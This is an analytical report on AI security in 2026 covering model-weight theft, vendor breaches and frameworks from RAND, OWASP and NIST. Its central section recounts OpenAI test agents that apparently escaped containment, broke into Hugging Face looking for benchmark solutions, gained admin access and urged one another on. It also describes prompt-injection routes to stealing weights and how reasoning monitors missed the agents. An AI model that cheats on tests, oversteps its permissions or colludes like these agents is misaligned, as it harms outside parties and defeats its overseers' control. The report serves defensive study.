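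One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, and guessed the model's web address (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026). Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had reached its systems. TNW concluded that the group had exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls and those of a vendor that held credentials.

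David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). For example, if 4,000 people have access and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in over a year, there is a 98% chance that at least one of them does. The leak came through a contractor, so Anthropic had to worry about more people than the partners' employees.

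Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but a group getting in by guessing an address is weak evidence about what a state has done. Because the group used the model through an interface, Anthropic could withdraw its access, which Meta and Mistral could not do. If the contractor had held the weights, the group could have kept them.

### The breaches at Fireworks

Criminals came closer to stealing weights in October 2026, when they broke into Fireworks AI, a hosting firm with more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks (2026) says that companies such as Uber and Shopify use it to train and run custom models, which is the last arrangement in the table.

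Attackers first used stolen internal credentials to reach customer accounts at the AI company Fireworks, which discovered the breach on 6 October. Later that month, someone compromised an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, moved from there to Fireworks' development machines, and ran an unauthorised program on them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the stolen material included billing information, data sets and credentials.

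The first breach also affected "incomplete models" for a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Chinese news site DoNews describes these as unfinished model weights (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). It adds that Fireworks reported no sign of leaked model data in its first notice, on 9 October. Customers learned of the leak a month later.

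These were customers' half-trained models, not a frontier developer's best one, and the attackers probably weren't looking for them. Fireworks linked the breaches to LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. Investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. But a half-trained model may contain private information from its training data, and thieves can sell the model even if they weren't looking for it.

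The software company Notion's experience shows that a customer can do little once its host has lost the data. Notion used Fireworks to classify conversations with its AI assistant and to run open models. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test material. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and on 4 November deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks. On 6 November it learned that real customer data might be involved, and the affected material turned out to include chat transcripts from under 1% of its customers' workspaces.

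Notion reacted quickly, but it deleted its data 11 days after the attackers had reached the development machines. Deleting less-needed transcripts earlier would have helped more. Notion is right that nobody breached its own systems, but passwords that customers had pasted into the chat could still have been exposed.

### Contracts that divide the work

A contract can at least settle in advance who must protect what. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a ready-made division of duties in its AI Controls Matrix, which covers 18 areas of security and gives separate guidance to model providers, application providers and the orchestrated-service providers in between. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) makes an application provider accountable for controls within its own infrastructure. If the bank ran the developer's model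 in its own data centre, it would seem to be accountable for protecting the weights there.

The guidance on audits is less suited to protecting model weights. It says every provider should have an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. For risk-based audits, it advises application providers to concentrate on integration security, checks on inputs and outputs, and protection of users. An auditor who followed this advice would test the bank's assistant for prompt injection but could easily overlook the terabytes of weights it runs on.

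The matrix is the most mature of the remedies because companies can write it into contracts today. Its audit guidance draws on OWASP's Top 10, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO standards, none of which specifies how strong an attacker the bank should plan for. The developer could fix this by adding a clause that requires SL3 for any machine that holds the weights. Few banks would pay for SL3 without a large discount.

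A contract also relies on the people who sign it to comply, and it can usually be enforced only after the damage is done. Mistral's customer may well have broken an agreement when its employee posted the model. Pogorelec points out that once weights leave the developer's own data centre, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract.

### Weights that open only on approved machines

Confidential computing could provide that enforcement. The developer sends the customer encrypted weights and keeps the key until the customer's machine proves that it is running approved software on approved hardware. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, said that the new standard "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products do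 the reverse.

To get the key, the program that will run the model first requests a random, single-use challenge from a separate service called a key broker. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the developer requires it, then sign a statement that combines the challenge with a fingerprint of the running software. Because each challenge works only once, an attacker can't reuse an old statement from an uncompromised machine. The broker checks the signatures and confirms that the chips' certificates haven't been revoked. It sends the key only if everything matches, and encrypts it so that only that program can use it. The developer can withdraw access later if the agreed conditions change.

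This would have suited Mistral's early customers, who presumably only wanted to use the model. The employee could still have copied the file, but the copy would have been useless on any other machine. This arrangement would have suited LLaMA's researchers less well, because many wanted to change the weights. At Fireworks, a similar check could in principle have kept the key from the attackers' unauthorised program, but development machines run new code all the time, and somebody would have had to approve each version. The check would not have helped with Mythos, because the forum's members used the model through its normal interface.

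The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs on an ordinary computer with made-up certificates and a placeholder key, and its 91 tests skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Passing them shows that the logic works, but a developer would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

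A harder problem is that the broker trusts whatever the chip signs, so an attacker who physically extracts the chip's signing key can use a fake machine to obtain the key to the weights. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips, and that OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. Confidential computing is therefore weakest in a customer's data centre, where the developer most needs it. The developer's guards can keep attackers away from the hardware in its own data centre, but the bank employs the guards in its data centre, and a dishonest customer could take a chip to a laboratory and work on it for months.

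### Hardware that never releases the weights

The most ambitious remedy is a sealed module, of the kind RAND allows for at SL5, that runs the model but cannot output the weights. The module would have to resist someone who owns it and can open it, which is a much stronger requirement than resisting a hacker on the network. A large model also runs across many chips, so the seal would have to cover all of them or the links between them.

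Nobody seems close to selling a tamper-proof module for frontier models. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what AI security most needs. Their paper, *AI Security Priorities*, describes the module as something to "design and build". Confidential computing came fourth for importance and the module eighth. Neither reached the top six for cost-effectiveness, where playbooks for responding to incidents came third. That ranking seems sensible for the field as a whole, since a playbook takes weeks to write and new chips take years. But a developer that expects to put dangerous models in customers' buildings would have to start on the chips now.

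Even with perfectly secure hardware, a customer could distil the model by asking it enough questions. The developer would find this harder to notice than on its own servers, because the bank wanted the model in its own data centre partly to keep outsiders from reading the prompts. The approved software could count requests and stop at an agreed limit without revealing the prompts to anyone. The bank would then have to accept that its assistant might stop answering customers at a limit the bank could not change.

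## An AI agent that breached another company during a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. In the cases covered above, a person or a company wanted the weights, the answers or the customer records.

### The test and the breach

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It tested them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, with fewer safeguards than it applies to the models it sells, so that it could see their full ability. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but containment failed, and they got into parts of OpenAI's research network and then into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a smaller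 part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test and went to Hugging Face to look for solutions. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they carried on because a public version of the grader also checked how a solver had reached the answer. The break-in did not improve their scores.

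| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using internet access it should not have |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and then resumes the tests |
| 9–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the activity, and it makes the connection to Hugging Face |
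| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it |

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also gained full administrator access to a group of research computers at OpenAI. OpenAI says that its products and customers' data were unaffected, and its account describes no theft of weights. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts at other online services.

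OpenAI released its first statement three days after Hugging Face's announcement and about seven weeks after OpenAI's staff had seen the first signs of the activity. In it, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents with software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it didn't use the software on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring using what it learned about the agents' actions.

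Hugging Face, the victim, tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards against misuse blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It used GLM-5.2 instead, an open model from Z.AI, one of the companies that US agencies accused of distillation that September. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions.

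Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI made larger changes. It encrypted the research model and withdrew it from use, isolated risky work more strictly, tightened access to weights and paused some training. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its staff must now pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

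Thirty minutes is a long time at the speed these agents worked. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. At that average rate, the agents would take about 80 more actions in those thirty minutes before the deadline.

### An insider that nobody can vet

The agents were insiders at OpenAI, which had put them on its network, and outsiders at Hugging Face. RAND's classes of attacker fit them poorly in either role, because RAND defines the classes partly by the people and time an operation uses. A person who took one action every two minutes, eight hours a day, would need almost 15 working weeks to take 17,600 actions.

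RAND's limits on outgoing data make stealing a terabyte impractical, but they would not have protected Hugging Face. Even at ten kilobytes per action, the whole intrusion comes to 176 megabytes, while RAND's SL4 example allows 50 gigabytes out per year. SL5's isolated network would have helped more, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't use it to attack another company. But OpenAI also thought it had isolated its agents, so the benefit depends on whether the isolation works.

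The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest to this case. It treats a misaligned or compromised model as a "distinct form of insider threat" but has no specific safeguards against one yet. However, one reason it gives for shielding the racks that hold weights is that an advanced model might send covert messages by varying the machines' radio emissions.

They argue that defences against states already overlap substantially with those needed against a misaligned model. This is true of isolation, signed code and two-person approval, but not of personnel measures such as reporting foreign contacts and interviewing former employers, which don't apply to an agent. A developer could still assign an agent one of the draft's sensitivity levels based on what it can access.

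Testing an agent's behaviour is the closest equivalent to a background check, but OpenAI's results show that one test may prove little. On ExploitGym, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, so a model that passed in that setting could behave very differently in another. Copies of the same model also behaved differently during the incident. Some declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the others from moving private data. OpenAI nevertheless learned of the intrusion from a security alert, not from these refusals. An agent that refuses to take part in an intrusion but doesn't report it is a poor safeguard, as a human employee would be.

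### Permissions that nobody granted

Application-security guidance covers agents more fully. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so it applies whether an agent is mistaken, misaligned or following instructions planted in text it reads. It also lists a compromised fellow agent as a possible trigger.

OWASP's remedies are harder to apply to a hacking test than to the bank's assistant. It recommends avoiding open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, but a model must run commands to show whether it can exploit software. It also recommends human approval for high-impact actions. That would work if the agents had to ask before contacting an outside system, but they had already got around the controls meant to prevent such contact.

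The entry mainly covers permissions that an organisation gives an agent without good reason. OpenAI had not given its agents permission to use the internet, but they gained access anyway. Least privilege still helps, because an agent that starts with fewer permissions has more restrictions to get past, but the builder also has to assume that the agent may attack those restrictions.

OWASP's separate list for agents, introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), covers more of what happened.

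| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions turn the agent to an attacker's purpose |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads as it runs |
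| 5. Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False material in the agent's memory changes its behaviour long afterwards |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents |
| 8. Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more damage at each one |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful |
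| 10. Rogue agents | The agent acts on its own course and may conceal it |

The last entry fits the incident best. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as "compromised or misaligned agents" that appear legitimate, almost the same words Thiergart and colleagues used three months later. The seventh entry partly fits. One OpenAI agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. The second agent had no authority to give permission, although nobody had forged its message.

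OWASP (2025) presents the list as a way to help organisations facing the risks of autonomous agents, and its examples come mostly from products in use, such as coding assistants. A frontier developer testing an unreleased model also runs agents, so it could use the list too. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* argues that "least agency", giving an agent no more independence than it needs, should apply as strictly to tests as to live products. The corporate security world treated the incident as its concern. Six days after OpenAI's admission, the alliance behind the AI Controls Matrix published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) for security chiefs who run agents.

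Those chiefs can learn from the failure, but a developer faces a different problem from the bank. The bank's assistant would still be useful with almost every tool removed, whereas a developer has to give a dangerous model real tools to find out how dangerous it is, and must isolate the test more strongly as models improve. NIST's *Key Practices* of October 2026, which cover training and testing, are more relevant to this case than either OWASP list.

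### Outside text near the weights

Developers also use agents for everyday programming and research. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to update an open-source library that the company uses to run its models. The agent reads the library's public bug reports, one of which contains a stranger's instructions to copy certain files elsewhere. If the agent has the engineer's permissions, and the engineer can read the weights, the stranger gains an insider's access without having to bribe an employee.

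In RAND's terms, prompt injection can give an OC1 amateur the access that an OC3 insider starts with. RAND left most prompt injection off its list, which was reasonable in 2024, when few agents had such access, but is much less reasonable for a developer whose agents write most of its code.

One of OWASP's best measures for the bank, giving an agent only the permissions of the person it is working for, is also weaker here. It limits the bank's assistant to one customer's records, but it lets an agent working for a custodian of the weights reach the weights. The developer has to give the agent less access than its user has, in line with NIST's draft text on least privilege.

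An attack that uses a planted instruction has to succeed at several stages before the weights are stolen, and the advice on stopping it is spread across different documents.

| Stage | Safeguard | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| The text arrives | Keep outside data in a staging area until it passes screening | SL5 draft |
| The agent follows it | Remove needless tools and permissions, and have the receiving system check each request | OWASP's Excessive Agency entry |
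| The agent's code reaches a machine with weights | Run only tested and signed code there, and keep AI-run experiments elsewhere | SL5 draft |
| The weights start to leave | Limit the volume of outgoing data | RAND and the SL5 draft |

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues warn that harmful content in outside data could lead to the theft of a protected model or sabotage of the developer's research. Their screening rule covers anything a model might read, including code, configuration files and images, and they single out text aimed at AI systems that review code. But they use the terms "jailbreak attempts" and "adversarial content", so an engineer who searched the draft for "prompt injection" would miss the most relevant controls.

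The draft is right to address AI code review. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy checks it, the same planted text may fool both, so the review adds little protection. A human reviewer or a differently trained model would be more independent. The draft also asks developers to record which version of the screening software examined each item, so that they can screen old material again when detection improves. Rescreening is useful for training data, which may sit unused for months, but it comes too late for a bug report that an agent acted on the day it arrived.

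No document covers the whole route in enough detail to build from. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a framework for agents' permissions third in importance among all AI security work. They ranked the study of "self-attacks", in which a model attacks the machines that host it, fifth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that one of its authors helped found a company that sells oversight of agents, but OpenAI's experience supports both rankings. The definition of self-attacks would include the intrusion into OpenAI's research network but not the one at Hugging Face.

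### Who answers for the damage

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions about liability and disclosure. The absence of malice matters much less for deciding who should bear the cost than for deciding whether anyone committed a crime.

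OpenAI should bear most of the responsibility for the breach. It chose the tasks, reduced the safeguards, ran the test environment and could have stopped the tests. The test was meant to find out whether the models could break into software, so it was foreseeable that they would try to break into whatever they could reach, and OpenAI's own staff had seen unauthorised internet access in May. OpenAI can fairly reply that it had tested the isolation beforehand and that the agents found flaws nobody knew about. Hugging Face was responsible for fixing the flaws in its own systems, but their existence did not give anyone permission to exploit them.

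Neither tradition settles this. RAND mainly considers harm to the public that follows theft of the weights. Every asset the SL5 draft protects belongs to the developer, so an attack that left those assets intact would count as a failure only indirectly. OWASP recognises that the damage from an agent depends on which systems it can reach, but it tells the operator how to prevent harm, not what the operator owes an outside party afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance divides duties among companies that supply one another, which doesn't cover Hugging Face because it had no part in OpenAI's test.

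The lack of a rule affected disclosure too. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, observed that by late July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI seven bullet points. OpenAI published a much fuller account four weeks later. A developer that tests agents capable of attacking outsiders could at least agree in advance to keep complete records of the agents' outside contacts, check those records against reported intrusions, and tell any victim within a fixed time. Hugging Face had to investigate for days without knowing whose agents it was dealing with, or whom to ask to switch them off.

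## Why the two traditions seldom cite each other

The safeguards that might have contained OpenAI's agents are spread across OWASP's lists, NIST's guidance, RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft. An engineer who starts with one of these needs its references to find the others. A few exist, but most are easy to miss and had little effect on the advice around them.

### Who cites whom

| Document | Text checked | Citations of the other tradition |
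|---|---|---|
| RAND's report on weights, 2024 | Full text and notes | MITRE's ATLAS, an early draft of NIST's attack taxonomy, and OWASP's list for web software |
| OWASP's entry on model theft, 2023 | References | None (RAND's full report came out the next year) |
| OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption, 2025 edition | Ten references | RAND's report, in eighth place |
| OWASP's announcement of its 2026 mappings | Frameworks named | None (OWASP names NIST's guidance and ATLAS) |
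| EU code of practice, 2025 | Security commitment and measures | None (neither OWASP nor NIST's control catalogue) |
| SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | All 30 references | None (its NIST references are general ones) |
| *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker and colleagues, 2026 | First 50 references | Cites both: RAND, and also OWASP, ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |

Three of the seven documents cite the other tradition, so "seldom" is fair. The exact proportion means little, because the sample is small and three of the documents come from OWASP. It is more useful to look at what each citation is used for.

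RAND's report mentions OWASP twice, both times in its appendix on attacks and in reference to the older Top 10 for web software. One mention supports the point that attackers often undermine access control, citing OWASP's ranking of broken access control as the most frequent category of vulnerability. The other points to OWASP's page on cryptographic failures. The report never mentions the Top 10 for language models, although the 2023 edition had an entry on model theft, which is the report's own subject. This omission is the best single piece of evidence that the two traditions work separately.

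RAND made more use of ATLAS. Three of its examples of attacks on AI come from MITRE's case studies: a malicious component in the popular model-building library PyTorch, a malicious notebook on Google's Colab programming service, and the MathGPT attack. But RAND did not organise its own list by ATLAS's tactics, because it wanted to concentrate on the theft of weights and spare readers outside the security industry some terminology. It made a similar choice about NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk, but labelled its groups of safeguards with the matching NIST categories. It did not add matching ATLAS labels, so a security team that tracks attacks in ATLAS has to do the matching itself.

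ATLAS covers both kinds of thief, so it may be fairer to count it as part of both traditions. RAND's only links to the application side would then be a draft taxonomy and a list about websites.

The reference list in the SL5 draft is more one-sided. Of its 30 items, 19 are US government documents on subjects such as secure rooms, encryption and radio leakage. For attacks on models themselves, Thiergart and colleagues rely on two academic surveys from 2018, five years before OWASP's first list for language models. They cite the surveys to support their admission that nobody can reliably detect adversarial content. This is still true, but a survey from 2018 is little help to an engineer deciding what to screen for in a bug report that an AI agent will read. NIST's taxonomy, updated in 2025, covers indirect prompt injection, and here the missing citation leaves the draft's advice seriously incomplete.

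OWASP cites RAND only once, and it chose the right document but made little use of it. RAND tells developers to look for anomalies across all users at once, to catch an attacker who spreads queries over many fictitious accounts, as happened in the distillation campaigns. OWASP's entry relies on quotas for each source and on monitoring for unusual resource use. The RAND document, listed as the entry's eighth reference, is more specific on this point, but nothing in the entry directs readers to that advice.

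Weight-security authors cite one another much more readily. RAND cites the safety policies that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2023, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind later used RAND's security levels in their own policies. The EU code kept RAND's report as its only example of outside guidance on security.

A missing citation doesn't prove that an author was unaware of the other work. Both traditions recommend giving each user as little access as possible, limiting the queries from one account, and revealing less about the probabilities a model assigns to each word. RAND recommends making those probabilities less precise at SL4, while OWASP recommends withholding them. Competent engineers could have arrived at any of these measures independently.

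### Documents that use both

*AI Security Priorities* is the strongest evidence against the premise that the two traditions seldom cite each other. Gekker and colleagues propose one programme of standards work that covers both traditions' problems. It includes a standard that spells out what each of RAND's security levels requires in practice, and another for detecting prompt injections spread over several turns of a conversation. For agents, they suggest monitoring that builds on OWASP's guidance and on MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance.

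They cite the 2023 edition of the OWASP list, which OWASP had replaced in November 2024. That edition is the last with a separate entry on model theft, so a reader who followed the reference would think the list covers stolen weights better than it now does.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a shared hub for AI security guidance first for cost-effectiveness and a standard vocabulary ninth, but neither reached the top ten for importance. They seem to have thought that scattered guidance was cheap to fix but not among the field's most serious problems. However, only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the priorities, and eight of the paper's twelve authors did the work at RAND or at Irregular, a security firm that serves frontier developers. OWASP volunteers might have ranked the priorities differently.

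NIST's draft AI 800-1 also connects the two traditions, at least in its subject, because it advises developers on protecting their weights and comes from an agency that writes guidance for ordinary users of AI. The Pentagon's planned framework for the AI it buys would be a third connection. NIST and the Pentagon both have to consider the whole system, whereas RAND and OWASP could each choose a part of it.

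### Ten people in three documents

Ten people appear as an author, or among those the authors thank, in at least two of three documents on frontier AI security.

| Person | RAND | Thiergart and colleagues | Gekker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijay Bolina | Thanked | Thanked | Author |
| Phil Venables | Thanked | Thanked | Thanked |
| Jason Clinton | Thanked | Thanked | |
| Sella Nevo | Author | | Author |
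| Dan Lahav | Author | | Author |
| Nicole Nichols | Thanked | | Author |
| Lisa Einstein | Thanked | | Author |
| Jason Matheny | Thanked | | Thanked |
| Omer Nevo | | Thanked | Author |
| Gil Gekker | | Thanked | Author |

Bolina was chief information security officer at Google DeepMind, Venables held the same post at Google Cloud, and Clinton is deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic. All three advised on RAND's levels and later on the standard for the highest level. RAND also thanked Anne Neuberger among its experts in 2024, and her criticism of developers' security spending accompanied the reviews of December 2026. So some of the people who helped with the scale now comment publicly on companies that reviewers have measured against it. This probably helps keep use of the levels consistent, but it also leaves fewer outsiders to question whether the levels are right.

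Lahav, Gekker and Omer Nevo all work for Irregular, which was called Pattern Labs when Lahav helped write RAND's report. The firm sells security testing and audits to frontier developers and governments. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could gain financially if the field adopts some of their recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check their paper for this reason.

OWASP's 2023 group had nearly 500 people, far more than the weight-security efforts. RAND named 18 of its experts, and the SL5 draft thanks 19 people. None of the contributors OWASP named listed OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Google is the clearest connection, since its staff contributed to OWASP's list while Bolina and Venables worked on weight security. Both groups include people with something to sell, but their different customers give a vendor of chatbot filters little reason to study armed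 guards, or Irregular to write a checklist for banks.

It's harder to say whether the two sides also have separate funders. RAND paid for its report with gifts from supporters it does not name, so outsiders can't tell whether the same donors also support application security.

Separate networks explain quite well why the SL5 draft builds on RAND, but less well why it leaves out OWASP, because the networks had some contact. RAND's interviewees included people from the security industry, and one of the experts it thanked, Nichols, later co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, published by Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor. OWASP had found RAND's report by November 2024, within months of its publication. People on each side could easily have known of the other's work and still decided it wasn't useful to them.

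### Readers who can do different things

The two sides may have been right to rarely cite each other, because their readers have different powers. RAND wrote for security teams at frontier developers and for the policymakers who deal with them, while enterprise guidance is for organizations that use AI applications, such as banks. Neither a bank nor a developer can do the other's part of the security work, so most of each side's advice would be useless to the other's readers.

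This explanation accounts for more of the cases than any other. It explains why OWASP dropped model theft from a list written for people who mostly have no model of their own to protect. It also fits the EU's AI Act, which gives the developer and the builder of a high-risk system separate duties under separate articles, and the safety policies, in which developers apply RAND's levels to their own weights but not to their customers' databases.

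The explanation that the two traditions have different readers fails when one organisation belongs to both groups. OpenAI develops frontier models and also runs agents, so before the Hugging Face incident it needed RAND's advice on isolation and OWASP's advice on permissions. A bank that runs a developer's model in its own data centre is in a similar position, because it has to protect both its own records and the model's weights.

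### Different assets and different attackers

The two traditions' focus on different assets only partly explains why they seldom cite each other. In the simplest cases, one protects weights and the other protects everything else. For example, one deals with a spy who copies a model, and the other with a payment reference that makes an assistant leak an account history. But this division doesn't explain the missing citation in RAND's report, because in 2023 OWASP was writing about stolen models while RAND was publishing an interim report on the same problem. It also doesn't explain distillation, in which the developer loses much of its model's value through the interface that OWASP tells builders to protect.

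The difference in attackers is a more convincing explanation at the top of RAND's scale. Nothing in OWASP's Top 10 would help much against an intelligence service that can exploit dozens of undisclosed software flaws, so RAND had little to gain from citing it at SL4 or SL5.

RAND could have gained a good deal from the application-side literature at SL2. One of its suggestions is to put a secret piece of text before every user's question, to limit an attacker's control over the answer, and to change that text periodically and whenever someone discovers it. OWASP had already warned in 2023 that no such measure was reliable. RAND itself had less confidence in its AI-specific measures than in its other ones, and the application side had the most experience with AI-specific measures.

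Neither difference has much to do with OpenAI's escaped agents. No human attacker had sent them, and they were trying to get the answers to a test, not a frontier model's weights or a bank's customer files.

### Evidence and vocabulary

RAND and OWASP also disagree about what counts as good evidence. RAND relied on experts, some of whom knew of secret operations, because it thought that counting only detected attacks would systematically underestimate the most advanced ones. OWASP now checks its votes against public databases, which would probably miss a theft by spies.

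The disagreement about evidence is a good reason for each side not to adopt the other's ratings, and nobody could convert RAND's odds of success into OWASP's ranks anyway. But it isn't a good reason to ignore the other side's examples. RAND borrowed cases from MITRE, used public databases to count almost 30,000 critical flaws in ordinary software over a decade, and even used one of OWASP's rankings, for websites. The disagreement matters mainly for attacks by states, so the two sides could have shared much of their material on other attacks.

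A more ordinary obstacle may be that the two traditions use different terms. RAND calls one kind of attack "prompt-triggered code execution", Thiergart and colleagues write about "adversarial content", and most OWASP readers would look up "prompt injection". The names for copying a model are even less consistent. RAND notes that Counterfit, a Microsoft testing tool, calls extraction "model inversion" and distillation "functional extraction". OWASP's Top 10 covers copying through queries under a heading about excessive consumption. Someone who searches one literature using the other's terms could easily conclude that it doesn't cover the subject.

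The two traditions seldom cite each other partly because of the field's history. According to Gekker and colleagues, "AI security" once meant mainly the study of inputs that fool a classifier, such as an altered image, and of defences against poisoned training data. Models were then small parts of larger systems, and few were valuable enough to attract spies. The two surveys in the SL5 draft date from that period. Protecting weights became part of the field later, as models grew more capable and valuable, and the people who took it up brought the language of espionage and secure buildings with them.

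### A common base in older NIST work

Both traditions can also cite NIST instead of each other. At SL2, RAND asks developers to follow NIST's framework for secure software development. At SL3, it adds the measures in SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. OWASP maps its 2026 list to NIST's guidance. A developer and a bank will find much the same advice on everyday matters such as passwords, encryption and access logs, whether they start from RAND or OWASP.

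Thiergart and colleagues chose NIST's control catalogue, which they describe as well tested and the usual choice of high-security organisations. An overlay also spares companies that already use the catalogue from starting again, and it shows only what SL5 adds. NIST had similar reasons for building its AI overlays on the same catalogue. In this case, the shared catalogue explains very well how two groups could write comparable documents without needing to refer to each other.

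The shared control catalog covers almost nothing that is new about AI. The SL5 draft extends an old control on malicious code to cover jailbreaks, but it cites no work on them. A shared control number can also make two documents look better coordinated than they are, as the two versions of SC-7(10) show.

### A sensible division of labour

There is a good case for keeping the two traditions separate. RAND could examine 38 ways to steal weights because it had set aside most other threats to AI. OWASP's list is useful because it is limited to ten risks, and an entry on state espionage would have replaced one that more of its readers face.

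Ordinary companies may also miss little by not reading RAND's framework. Many of the experts RAND spoke to thought that plenty of organisations outside frontier AI already had many of the listed safeguards, especially at the lower levels. A bank with a competent security team would recognise most of SL1 and SL2, and would have no use for the measures above those levels unless it held someone's model weights.

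The weakness of this argument is that attackers can ignore the division. RAND warned developers that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because attackers can reach the weights by more than one route. The same reasoning applies to the two traditions.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of breaking into a developer's network and a 40% chance of succeeding by planting instructions for one of the developer's coding agents. If the two are independent and the thief tries both, there is a 43% chance that at least one attempt will work. Halving the risk of a break-in lowers that only to about 42%, while halving the risk from planted instructions lowers it to 24%. A team that had read only weight-security guidance might well spend its money on securing the network.

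The division works when an attack begins and ends on one side. The developer is responsible for dealing with a bribed engineer, and the bank is mostly responsible for dealing with a poisoned payment reference. The division works badly when an attack crosses from one side to the other, such as when a thief uses a bank's leaked key to distil a model, or a stranger uses a bug report to give instructions to an agent that can reach the weights. Nobody assigns such cases across the two traditions, as a manager would within a company. NIST comes closest to doing so, but it has yet to publish the control text of its overlay for developers.

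Better cross-references would help, and neither side would have to cover the other's subject. OWASP could refer readers who host a frontier developer's weights to RAND's levels, with a sentence explaining why. The SL5 draft could cite NIST's taxonomy where it tells developers to screen outside data. Thiergart and colleagues have asked for comments on their draft, so they could make that change in the next version.
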